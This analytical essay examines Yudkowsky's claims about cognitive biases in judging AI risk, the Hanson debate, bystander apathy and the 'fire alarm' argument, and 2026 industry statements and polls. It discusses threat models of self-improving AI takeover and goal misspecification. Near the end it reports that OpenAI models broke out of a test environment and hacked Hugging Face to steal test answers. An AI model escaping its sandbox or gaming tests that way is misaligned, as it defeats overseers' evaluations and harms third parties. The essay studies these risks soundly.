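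He cites a 1996 experiment in which Barrett and Keil asked people about God. Participants firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once. But when they retold stories about God, such as one in which God saved people from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors and effectors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. They made the same mistake, though to a lesser degree.

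Participants gave the computer human limits on attention and location, but Yudkowsky reports no test of whether they also gave it human motives, so the result is better evidence that people underestimate what an AI could do than that they trust it to be kind. Even that evidence is limited, because anyone retelling a story has to put its events in some order.

Assuming that an AI has human motives could lead to a catastrophe. A builder who pictures the system as a person will expect certain behaviour before examining its design, and may switch it on because the imagined person seems decent. The same habit can also make people too afraid. In the film *The Matrix*, a program called Agent Smith feels disgust for humanity, and a viewer who expects real machines to feel that way is also treating them as people.

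Yudkowsky was writing about minds built from scratch, whereas today's leading AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Asking what a person would say next is now a fairly good way to predict what such a system will produce, so treating it as a person is less of a mistake than he expected. Doing so could still mislead someone about how the system will act, as opposed to what it will write. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also warns against the opposite error of treating AI as a "mere machine", which once led people to insist that computers could never draw pictures anyone would find beautiful.

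### Thinking of Einstein

Yudkowsky says that when people hear the word "intelligence", they think of Einstein instead of humans in general. They compare a professor with an IQ of 160 to a rich chief executive with an IQ of 120 and conclude that intelligence doesn't matter all that much. But this comparison is only between humans, and it leaves out the much larger gap between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that on a scale from an amoeba to a human, the whole range from a village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot.

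Someone who thinks of Einstein will imagine a superintelligent AI as very good at chess and mathematics, but perhaps not at persuading people or planning years ahead. They will then think that intelligence is no match for a gun, although people needed intelligence to invent guns. An observer of early humans would have seen soft animals without claws or armour and would not have guessed that their descendants would drive tanks.

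He describes three ways this could lead to disaster. A builder may be careless about what a system does because it seems too weak to hurt anyone. The few people who fund work on existential risks may spend their money on other dangers. AI researchers in general may ignore the problem, so nobody has developed good safety methods by the time they can build a powerful system.

People who underestimate what intelligence can do also underestimate how much an AI could help against disease or other existential risks, so humanity might overlook its best hope of survival. This is why Yudkowsky put "Positive and Negative Factor" in the chapter's title. Someone who corrected this error would think AI more important, but would not yet know whether to fear it more.

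He cites no experiment showing that people think of Einstein, or that doing so lowers their estimates. The comparison with other animals is also weak because no single human invented the tank. People accumulated the necessary knowledge over thousands of years, and a person who grew up alone in a forest would not be much more dangerous than a chimpanzee. Predicting what one isolated AI could do depends heavily on how much of humanity's power comes from individual brains and how much from shared knowledge.

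### The giant cheesecake

Yudkowsky used giant cheesecakes to illustrate the error of going straight from what a system could do to what it will do. In his example, a more intelligent cook can make a larger cheesecake, so a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The reasoning fails because nobody has given a reason why a superintelligence would want to make them. *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, still uses his passage to explain the error.

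Yudkowsky gives serious examples that lead to opposite conclusions. One person says that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so nobody should build it. Another says that it could develop medicines that save millions of lives, so somebody should. Neither considers what the AI's goals would be. The first argument may lead people to give up a safe system, and the second may lead them to build a dangerous one for the sake of the medicines.

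Yudkowsky finds the same error in a common reason for despair. Some people told him that safe AI is impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove its makers' restrictions. But an AI's ability to do this doesn't give it a reason to. Yudkowsky says he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. An AI with good aims would have a similar reason not to change those aims, though it might still change them by accident. He thought preventing such accidents would take techniques like those engineers use to prove that a computer chip is correct.

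This is more a mistake in logic than a bias of the kind shown in experiments. Anyone can find it in an argument by looking for the missing step about aims, but Yudkowsky gives no evidence of how often people make it or which version is more common.

### The speed of research and the speed of the machine

AI research had been slow for fifty years, so people expected a finished AI to develop slowly too. Yudkowsky thought they were confusing the speed of the research with the speed of the AI itself, and he used the first nuclear reactor to show the difference. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court in Chicago. The work took a long time, but once the pile was large enough, the neutrons determined how fast the reaction grew, however slowly the pile had been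 built.

Whether the reaction grew depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI that improves itself, with *k* as the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of about

1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

improvements, counting itself, and then progress stops. If *k* is 1.0006, the number made in each round doubles about every 1,155 rounds and has no limit. Researchers could work steadily for years, move *k* slightly past 1, and find that the system was suddenly improving far faster than they could follow.

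People who expect AI to develop slowly will also expect plenty of warning. They may put off safety work until AI arrives, although Yudkowsky thought that work would itself take years. He noticed that people also delay because they stop calling something AI as soon as a machine can do it, so AI always seems to lie in the future.

Yudkowsky is right that slow research does not imply a slow machine, but we can't infer from the reactor that *k* will ever exceed 1 for an AI. The physics of uranium kept Fermi's *k* nearly constant from one generation of neutrons to the next, whereas an AI might make the easy improvements first and find each later one harder. Yudkowsky thought large jumps were probable, but he also assumed they would happen because he considered that cautious. Caution is a good reason to plan for a sudden jump, but not evidence that one is likely.

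### Confidence that a system will be friendly

Yudkowsky thinks AI builders who wrongly believe their AI will be friendly are on an especially direct route to catastrophe. Civil engineers can explain why a particular bridge will carry 30 tonnes, he writes, but alchemists who expected a recipe to turn lead into gold could not have explained why it wouldn't turn gold into lead. He imagines AI researchers combining methods that work until they have an intelligent system, without understanding how the whole system operates. They would then expect it to be friendly in the way alchemists expected gold. He adds that their ignorance need not be fatal if they recognize it.

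His main example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then make that happiness their goal. A system trained this way might behave well while it is weak, because it can only produce smiles by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiles. Its builders would have seen it work in tests and felt justified in trusting it.

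Yudkowsky compares this to a story about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. In the story, a neural network passed its tests but had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. He admits the story may be apocryphal. Hibbard replied that the comparison does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general.

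This is the catalogue's overconfidence applied to a new subject, so the general experiments give it some support, but none of them measured how sure engineers are about a machine's goals. Yudkowsky also misjudged one of his own examples when he likened early researchers to alchemists for believing that a layered neural network trained by backpropagation would be intelligent. Networks of this kind now hold conversations and write software. Their makers still understand only part of how they work, as he feared, but he was wrong to treat this lack of understanding as a sign that the method would fail.

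### From making mistakes to underestimating

If people misunderstand AI, their estimates of its danger are probably wrong, but could be too high or too low. Most of the errors Yudkowsky describes can have either effect.

| Error | Support Yudkowsky offers | How it could make people too calm | How it could make people too alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a machine as a person | One experiment, and the history of biology | A clever machine will be kind | A clever machine will resent its makers |
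| Thinking of Einstein | Comparison with other animals | AI is no match for guns or money | People overlook how AI could reduce other dangers |
| Giant cheesecake | Invented examples | AI could cure diseases, so it will | AI could kill everyone, so it will |
| Confusing two speeds | The first nuclear reactor | There will be plenty of warning | No clear example |
| Confidence about friendliness | General research on overconfidence, and past failures | This design is safe | No design could be safe |

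The errors on the list tend to make people calmer about AI, particularly the confusion about speed. But Yudkowsky chose the errors, and he already believed that people were too calm. The catalogue can also explain excessive fear. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) makes a similar argument, calling fear of AI a cognitive bias that comes from our evolved psychology. Yudkowsky also used evolved psychology to explain why people trust machines too much, so general facts about how the mind evolved can't settle which view is right.

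A better argument that people underestimate the danger concerns AI itself rather than the people judging it. Yudkowsky describes a powerful AI as an "optimization process", which steers the world towards a small set of outcomes out of a vast number of possible ones. Only a few of the possible outcomes are good for people. Builders who don't understand what they are aiming at will probably miss, just as someone who nails boards together at random probably won't build a wagon. On this view, mistakes about AI matter even if people don't lean towards optimism, because most of those mistakes lead to bad outcomes.

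In a 2016 reply at Econlib, an economist called the lack of automatic niceness a "flimsy reason to worry", since no creature or group, including humanity, is automatically nice. Yudkowsky could answer that people restrain one another because they have similar needs and roughly equal power, which a superintelligence might not share. The disagreement is then about how hard it is to give an AI good aims and how powerful it would become. Research on biases can't settle either question, so the argument needs its own evidence.

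There is also a way for catastrophe to follow from mistakes that lean in neither direction. Suppose ten teams could each build the same dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one team goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The catastrophe would probably happen even though nine out of ten judgements would be correct on average and the average team might be too cautious. This fits Yudkowsky's image of the button, because the person who presses it will be whoever is most convinced it is harmless. This is a reason to worry about the most confident builders, but not a reason to think officials, forecasters or the public underestimate the danger.

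### Analysts and policymakers

A few months before the book came out, Woocher (2008), a researcher at the United States Institute of Peace, applied much of the same psychology to warnings about coups, civil wars and genocides. *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* concluded that the analysts who give warnings will tend to overestimate risks, while the policymakers who receive them will tend to resist acting.

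Woocher's case against the analysts rests mainly on availability bias. People remember the one coup that happened better than the twenty that might have happened but didn't, so coups seem more common than they are. Analysts also spend time building detailed scenarios, and imagining an event in detail makes it seem more likely. Woocher cites research by the American psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts who worked through scenarios gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

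Policymakers face a different problem, which is that prevention costs money now, while the disaster may never come. People often gamble on a large possible loss to avoid a small certain one. Suppose a $1 million programme would remove a 1% chance of losing $200 million. The expected loss is $2 million, so the programme is worth buying, but a minister who refuses it will usually look right, because 99 times in 100 nothing happens. Woocher also blames scope neglect and hindsight bias. Hindsight bias leads policymakers to remember the disasters that analysts missed and forget the ones they helped to prevent.

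Woocher does not discuss AI, but people who research AI catastrophes resemble the analysts he describes. Their job is to imagine how things could go wrong, which on his account would raise their estimates of the risk. Governments could still be doing too little, even if the risk is lower than these researchers estimate. The claim that people underestimate the risk could therefore be right about government budgets without being true of the researchers' estimates.

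His paper also argues that people tend to treat an event as nearly impossible if they can't picture how it would happen. He thinks this is most serious for events without precedent, such as nuclear terrorism. Earlier massacres in Rwanda had killed a few thousand people, and forecasters may have stayed too close to those numbers before the 1994 genocide, in which 800,000 died. An AI catastrophe would also be unprecedented, so specialists who have written detailed scenarios might overestimate its likelihood, while people who have never imagined one might underestimate it.

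Woocher called his conclusion far from definitive, partly because some biases have no fixed direction. An analyst who neglects base rates, meaning how often similar events happen, will guess too high or too low depending on the case. Woocher reviewed other people's experiments and did not compare real warnings with what followed. He also thought professional analysts were probably less biased than most people, since their job is to question assumptions and seek several sources.

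Yudkowsky wanted evaluators to remove their own biases, while Woocher suggested that analysts might use policymakers' biases to get warnings heard, for instance by presenting prevention as an investment instead of a cost. That might work, but an official who finds out that analysts word their warnings to produce action will have good reason to discount the next one.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

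In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Both men knew the research on biases well, so they could argue about how to apply it without first debating whether it was true.

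Hanson had long distrusted explanations of other people's errors. In a post that Econlib (2007) quoted, he said that each side in a controversy needs a theory of why the other side is biased, or observers will wonder why reasonable people disagree. He thought people were not critical enough of such theories. Hanson (2008, *In bias, meta is max*) shared Yudkowsky's worry that people use what they know about bias against their opponents. The companion chapter contains the kind of theory Hanson distrusted, since it explains why people who aren't worried about AI are wrong.

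In his post "Test Near, Apply Far", he argued that because new theories are easy to invent, people should first test them on subjects with plenty of evidence, then rely on the ones that pass to predict the distant future. Companies asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast that far ahead. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the method should test it on many questions whose answers would soon be known.

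Hanson had followed this approach earlier in the debate with the case of Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build still better ones. His team had working versions of video conferencing and linked documents by 1968. If a small group could ever improve its own tools fast enough to leave everyone else behind, this one should have had a good chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

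Yudkowsky replied by asking which tested theory, before human beings existed, would have predicted what they would do to the planet. Hanson conceded that an observer might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. Hanson's standard protects people from bad new theories, but it can also make them miss something with no close precedent, which is the mistake Woocher feared about nuclear terrorism.

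Yudkowsky also argued that several theories can fit the past but predict different futures. Computing power had grown exponentially for decades. That growth might depend on time alone, on how much money companies invest, or on how much thinking researchers do. These explanations fit the past about equally well because researchers' brains ran at the same speed throughout, but they predict different growth when computers do the research themselves.

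Hanson answered that hundreds of economists had spent decades testing growth models, while Yudkowsky was asking people to trust theories that nobody else had checked. Yudkowsky then read Hanson's own paper on how machine intelligence would affect growth and objected that it didn't consider minds that think faster than people. He asked Hanson to state his rule for when a theory has had enough testing, so that Hanson could not apply it only to conclusions he disliked. Yudkowsky was in effect warning against disconfirmation bias, and he did so properly by naming a model that might fail the same test. Hanson replied that the simplest models use a single quantity for labour, which already combines the number of workers, their hours and their speed.

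In "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky tried to identify what divided him and Hanson. He complained that Hanson's models treated AIs as "little black boxes" that resembled humans, only cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky had warned of anthropomorphism in the companion chapter, and now he was accusing an expert of it. Hanson found this odd, because people usually complain that economic models leave out too much of human nature. The simplest models assume that everyone is selfish, lives for ever and makes no mistakes, so an economist can hardly tell whether the agents in them are people or machines. When Hanson asked which human details were excessive, Yudkowsky instead named something the models lacked, an AI's ability to expand its own brain and redesign itself. Hanson replied that his models could treat this as product improvement. That returned them to the factual question he said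 they had been debating all along, which was how fast such improvement would go.

In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson seemed content with a future in which AIs with all sorts of aims did most of the world's work and the existing legal system protected people. Yudkowsky expected such AIs to cooperate in cutting humans out of the system. He suspected that some of the emotion in the disagreement came from Hanson's picture of the future, and acknowledged that Hanson could suspect the same of him.

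They also discussed asking an outsider to judge, and Hanson suggested his colleague Garrett Jones, an economist who studies intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky first wanted to know whether Hanson had already discussed the issue with Jones. He said he would not cite a researcher who shared one of his views, because he had "contaminated" that person by talking to him about his other opinions. This put the research on anchoring to practical use, and was more useful than either man's guess about the other's feelings.

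In "The Bad Guy Bias", Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that people focus too much on malice and too little on harm nobody intends. Hanson quoted a newspaper article on experiments in which people judged harm that someone causes by acting to be worse than harm that someone merely allows. Nations spend heavily on fighting terrorism but give less attention to dangers that kill far more people. He expected the bias to make people worry more about the evil intentions of aliens than about accidental catastrophes. Yudkowsky said that people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI, when he wanted them to understand how a well-meant project could go wrong. If they were right, someone could be too afraid of terrorists with AI and not afraid enough of its ordinary developers. But the article wasn't about AI, and neither man had more than personal experience to show that the bias applies to it.

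"Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." is Yudkowsky's fullest attempt to explain why his predictions sound stranger than they are. It uses the example of a man who bought a ticket in a new Australian lottery and put his chance of winning at 50%, because he would either win or not. Telling him that he won't win sounds like a bold forecast, but it only corrects his focus on one outcome among millions. Yudkowsky called such a statement an "antiprediction". In his view, "aliens won't have a sense of humour" is another, because it only places aliens outside the small range of possible minds that are human.

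He then applied the idea to speed. He argued that an AI that improves itself explosively would probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ steps of computation or more than 10¹⁹, because the range in between is fairly narrow. For a processor running at two billion steps a second, that means less than a week or more than a century. This argument is much weaker than the lottery example. The draw makes all lottery tickets equally likely, but nothing similar makes each tenfold range of computing steps equally likely. Measured in years, the range he treated as narrow covers most of the century. He himself called this version of the argument naive, and it resembles the ticket buyer's mistake, since both men based their odds on how they had divided up the possibilities.

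In the debate, Yudkowsky also described a path he thought unlikely, and wrote that it would count against him to some degree if it happened. Programmers with only partial understanding would use huge amounts of hardware to build a system that does many tasks well. Because the system couldn't do AI research, its makers would push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. The AI systems of the early 2020s developed in much this way, over several years and with enormous amounts of computing. They have since begun to do AI research, the stage at which he expected the sudden jump.

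## The bystander explanation for inaction on AI, from 2008 to 2026

Bystander apathy, the last entry in the 2008 catalogue, makes people in a group slower to respond to a danger, whereas the biases described so far distort what people believe about it. Yudkowsky thought this might help explain why so few people worked on existential risks.

### Smoke and seizures

In the late 1960s the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). When one student sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, only 10% of the students reported it, even as the room grew hazy.

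If people in groups behaved as they do alone, the chance that at least one of three would report the smoke would be

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%.

Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between 38% and 98% is far too wide to be luck.

In another experiment, participants heard a student in another room apparently having an epileptic seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% helped, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people were listening. Given more time, everyone in the first group and 62% of the second helped. The 31% is the rate for each person, but Yudkowsky describes it as how often five bystanders helped, and says that larger groups are less likely to act even collectively. If five such people acted independently, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. The seizure experiment therefore doesn't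 support his claim about whole groups, although the smoke experiment does.

Psychologists usually give two explanations for the bystander effect. The first is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because somebody else might. The effect shrinks or disappears when people believe the victim depends on them in particular, so the psychologist Robert Cialdini advises anyone in trouble to ask a specific bystander for help. The second is pluralistic ignorance, in which people each take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. For example, passers-by may not know whether a man lying in an alley is having a heart attack or sleeping off a drink. Each tries to look calm while glancing at the others, so they all see people who seem calm.

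The participants in the seizure experiment could not see one another, so other people's calm faces can't have misled them. Selfishness can't explain why people stayed in the room in the smoke experiment, because everyone there appeared to be in danger.

### "Why aren't more people doing something about it?"

Yudkowsky's ten answers to this question about existential risks draw on the rest of the catalogue:

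- People are overconfident and too optimistic.
- They concentrate on one very specific future and ignore the others.
- They can't recall any past extinction.
- They think the past was predictable, so they expect few surprises.
- They don't realise how hard it is to prepare for an emergency without hindsight.
- They prefer charities that are more likely to succeed, however small the stakes.
- They take good news about a technology's benefits as news that it is safe.
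- They have seen films in which somebody saves the world.
- They can get moral satisfaction more easily by giving to other causes.
- They find extinction so unpleasant that they look hard for reasons why it won't happen, and not for reasons why it will.

He then added bystander apathy as an explanation. Someone who asks why others aren't reacting is doing what the students in the smoke-filled room did, and "may have just answered [their] own question."

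If he is right, other people's calm is still evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a passer-by looks into the smoky room, thinks there is an even chance of a fire, and knows that nobody reports harmless steam. If a person sitting alone does nothing, the chance of a fire falls to 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. If a group of three does nothing, it falls only to 0.62 / 1.62, or 38%. The group's inaction should therefore reassure the passer-by less than the single person's, even though three people could have noticed a fire instead of one.

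### The fire alarm essay

Yudkowsky returned to the smoke experiment in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Many researchers thought that AGI was decades away and that work on its safety could wait.

Yudkowsky thought people respond to fire alarms because an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, and he could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire. He thought people who sit still in smoke believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really worried about what the others will think of them.

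Yudkowsky predicted that no advance in AI would serve as such a signal, because people would be able to argue about every one. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, people learned partly that machines had improved and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Leading researchers had suggested in articles that they would be convinced AGI was near only when they could see how to build it, stopped finding their own work difficult, or found a machine impressive to talk to. He replied that researchers at the frontier always find their work difficult, because they are paid to do whatever is hard that year, and that a machine that impressed them in conversation might already be an AGI.

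His historical cases were flight and nuclear power. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People who knew less were more surprised. Some well-known intellectuals still called heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights flew, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from headlines about Hiroshima.

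Fermi is as poor an example here as in the 2008 chapter, because the estimate cited is apparently the 10 per cent he defended to Szilard and Rabi. Yudkowsky also chose these cases knowing how they ended, though he accepts that some experts who said "fifty years" were roughly right. He argues only that an expert who can't see how to do something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty, which would make the feeling weak evidence about the date.

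Yudkowsky describes testing a panel of eminent researchers who had just agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50% to 60% on these puzzles. A few months later one reached about 70%, still below the level named. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had been repeating a respectable opinion without any model of how fast the field was moving.

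The essay also offers readers a test of their own doubts. Someone who feels too uncertain about AI to act can imagine that everyone else gave the same odds and agreed on what to do. If acting would then feel easy, the hesitation was about other people's views. Waiting for better evidence won't remove it, because new evidence will be open to argument too. He had seen the same kind of delay among donors to his institute. People who said they would give next year often said so again a year later.

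### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, agreed with about half of the essay in a long reply (Grace, 2021). She accepted that fear of embarrassment probably makes people less cautious, but she disputed how alarms work and whether anyone needs one.

In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment that added an alarm, people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left promptly when a fire warden in a vest told them to go. When a Woolworths in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals. This evidence is thin, and Grace says that nobody wrote up the filmed repeat. Still, it is a problem for Yudkowsky's theory, because an alarm can't assure people that everybody agrees it is time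 to leave if they know that others sometimes ignore alarms.

Grace thinks fire alarms work in several ordinary ways. They wake people up, and they are painfully loud. They also give a nervous person a reason to act other than their own fear. In a school or a dormitory, an alarm is also an order to leave, and staff will enforce it even if they suspect burnt toast. Whoever wrote that rule did so calmly and long beforehand, when caution could not make them look frightened.

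She also doubts that groups sit paralysed until a signal frees them. Usually one person asks whether anyone can smell something, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. The first person to leave makes it less embarrassing for the second, and eventually those outside form a group that others can join without standing out. Fear of embarrassment slows this down but seldom stops it. She gives several cases in which concern grew, mostly without an alarm:

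| Danger | How concern grew, in Grace's account |
|---|---|
| The ozone hole | A few worried people investigated. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and countries began to ban CFCs, the chemicals responsible. |
| Recombinant DNA | A few people worried about certain experiments. Concern spread until scientists met at Asilomar, though some opposed it to the end. |
| Climate change | Different people treated different fires and speeches as the alarm, and none of these settled the matter for everyone. |
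| Covid | Concern rose and fell in waves, and people disagreed strongly throughout. |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima came closest to an alarm, but the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. |

Grace says she knew some of this history only slightly. Her list has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's, since it would leave out any danger that people never came to worry about. The cases show that concern can spread while the evidence is still disputed, but not that it spreads fast enough. Grace suspected that coordinated action on AI would come too late.

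She also asks whether the experiments show a bias at all. Three people who each doubt that the smoke means fire have more information between them than one person does, so perhaps people alone are too easily alarmed. The students who stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire and had paid little attention to the others. They did not say they had been afraid of looking silly. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. People alone typically noticed the smoke within five seconds, but in groups the first person took about twenty.

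Grace suspects that the fear of looking cowardly is only part of the explanation. She would find it just as hard to walk out of a quiet room if banknotes were falling past the window, although nobody would think her a coward for going. She calls people "groupstruck" when being watched hampers them in any way. If she is right, the effect discourages anything unusual, so it will stop people from raising the alarm only while doing so is unusual. Once a worried group exists, its members may feel more pressure to sound worried than calm.

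Her remedies come from the parts of an alarm that work:

- Somebody can go first and accept the embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next person.
- A company can give one person the authority to halt a project, like a fire warden.
- Officials can write cautious rules well before an emergency, when nobody looks frightened for proposing them.
- People can discuss a worry in pairs or small groups before raising it in a large one.
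- Researchers can publish evidence that a worried person can cite, such as surveys of experts.
- People who think an alarm is necessary can build one, by choosing a measurable result and agreeing beforehand what everyone will do when a system reaches it.

Yudkowsky had concluded that people should act now because no alarm would ever come. Grace considered this a poor reason to act now, and advised readers to estimate how much their friends' opinions had influenced them and correct for it.

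### Later research on bystanders

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, so the effect is real but much smaller than the famous experiments suggest. The reduction was also smaller when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors who did nothing, which is a reason for caution about the 10% figure from the smoke experiment.

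The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them sooner. *The Psychologist* describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% helped if they were alone and 6% if somebody was with them. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* concludes from the 2011 analysis that the effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, but Fischer and colleagues' own summary says that it weakens in dangerous emergencies and disappears only in some of them.

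In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues later studied street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim. The odds that someone would step in rose by about 10% with each additional bystander.

This doesn't contradict the laboratory work, because most individuals did nothing even though the victim usually got help. The average conflict had 16 bystanders, and fewer than four of them intervened. PsyPost notes that the definition of helping was broad enough to include a calming touch, and that many of the bystanders may have been drinking. Philpot and colleagues also counted everyone present as a bystander, which would include friends of the people fighting.

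These results are less reassuring for AI than for street fights. A fight is obviously an emergency, but people disagree about whether AI is one, which makes it more like the smoke in the experiment. And while one or two people can break up a fight, one company that stops building powerful AI does not stop the others.

### Statements from inside the industry

In 2017 Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep dismissing talk of extinction almost until AGI arrived. That prediction failed in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Earlier that year, more than 30,000 people had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. One of them was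 Elon Musk, who, as Dawn points out, later founded his own AI company.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which warns that AI may soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that progress. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

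A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nolan reports that this alarmed people across the industry, so it is the best candidate so far for a fire alarm. But it did not lead them to agree on what to do. The letter's signatories ask for the means to slow down but do not ask anyone to use them yet, and The Decoder observes that they disagree with one another. Yudkowsky's narrower prediction, that no single event would settle the argument, has held up so far.

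Of the first day's signatories, 267, nearly a quarter, kept their names off the list. They may have feared their employers more than their colleagues' opinion of them, but either way they did not feel safe speaking out. The other 867 followed Grace's recommendation and made it easier for others to sign.

### What the polls show

The American public is worried too. Roser (2026) compared five surveys with random samples in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and in every one more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Concern was more common than excitement among both Democrats and Republicans.

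*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), so many of the 73% may not share Yudkowsky's particular fear. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) reports that 64% chose that description in an October poll.

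Pew's figures don't neatly fit either side of the 2017 argument. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, after millions of people had started using ChatGPT. Yudkowsky didn't expect one product to change so many minds. Grace expected concern to build gradually as evidence accumulated, but the share has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, even though AI systems have improved enormously. People who were already worried may have become more so.

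These polls show that most Americans are concerned, but common knowledge also requires people to know that others are concerned, and to know that the others know it. Pluralistic ignorance can persist in a country where 73% of people are worried if each of them thinks the rest are not. A poll could test this by asking people both what they think and what they believe everybody else thinks, but none of these figures come from such a question. Widely reported polls and a public list of names must have made worried people feel less alone than they did in 2017. It is now hard to argue that people in the industry keep quiet because nobody respectable has spoken.

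People don't agree on who should act or how. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Company employees also look to the government, and American officials worry about China. This resembles diffusion of responsibility more than pluralistic ignorance. The letter asks the US government specifically for help, which is similar to Cialdini's remedy. Some of the public's inaction may have a simpler cause, since Coleman and colleagues found that people can worry about extinction and still put healthcare first.

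### Competition

Yudkowsky's explanations for inaction in 2008 were all psychological. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" give an economic one, that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In the invented example below, the first number in each pair is for Lab A, and higher numbers are better.

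| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each lab gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had by slowing down together. A fire alarm would not help them, because both could understand the danger perfectly, know that the other understood it, and still race. They need a way to check on each other and punish cheating. A student in the smoke does not need this, because anyone who walks out alone is safe.

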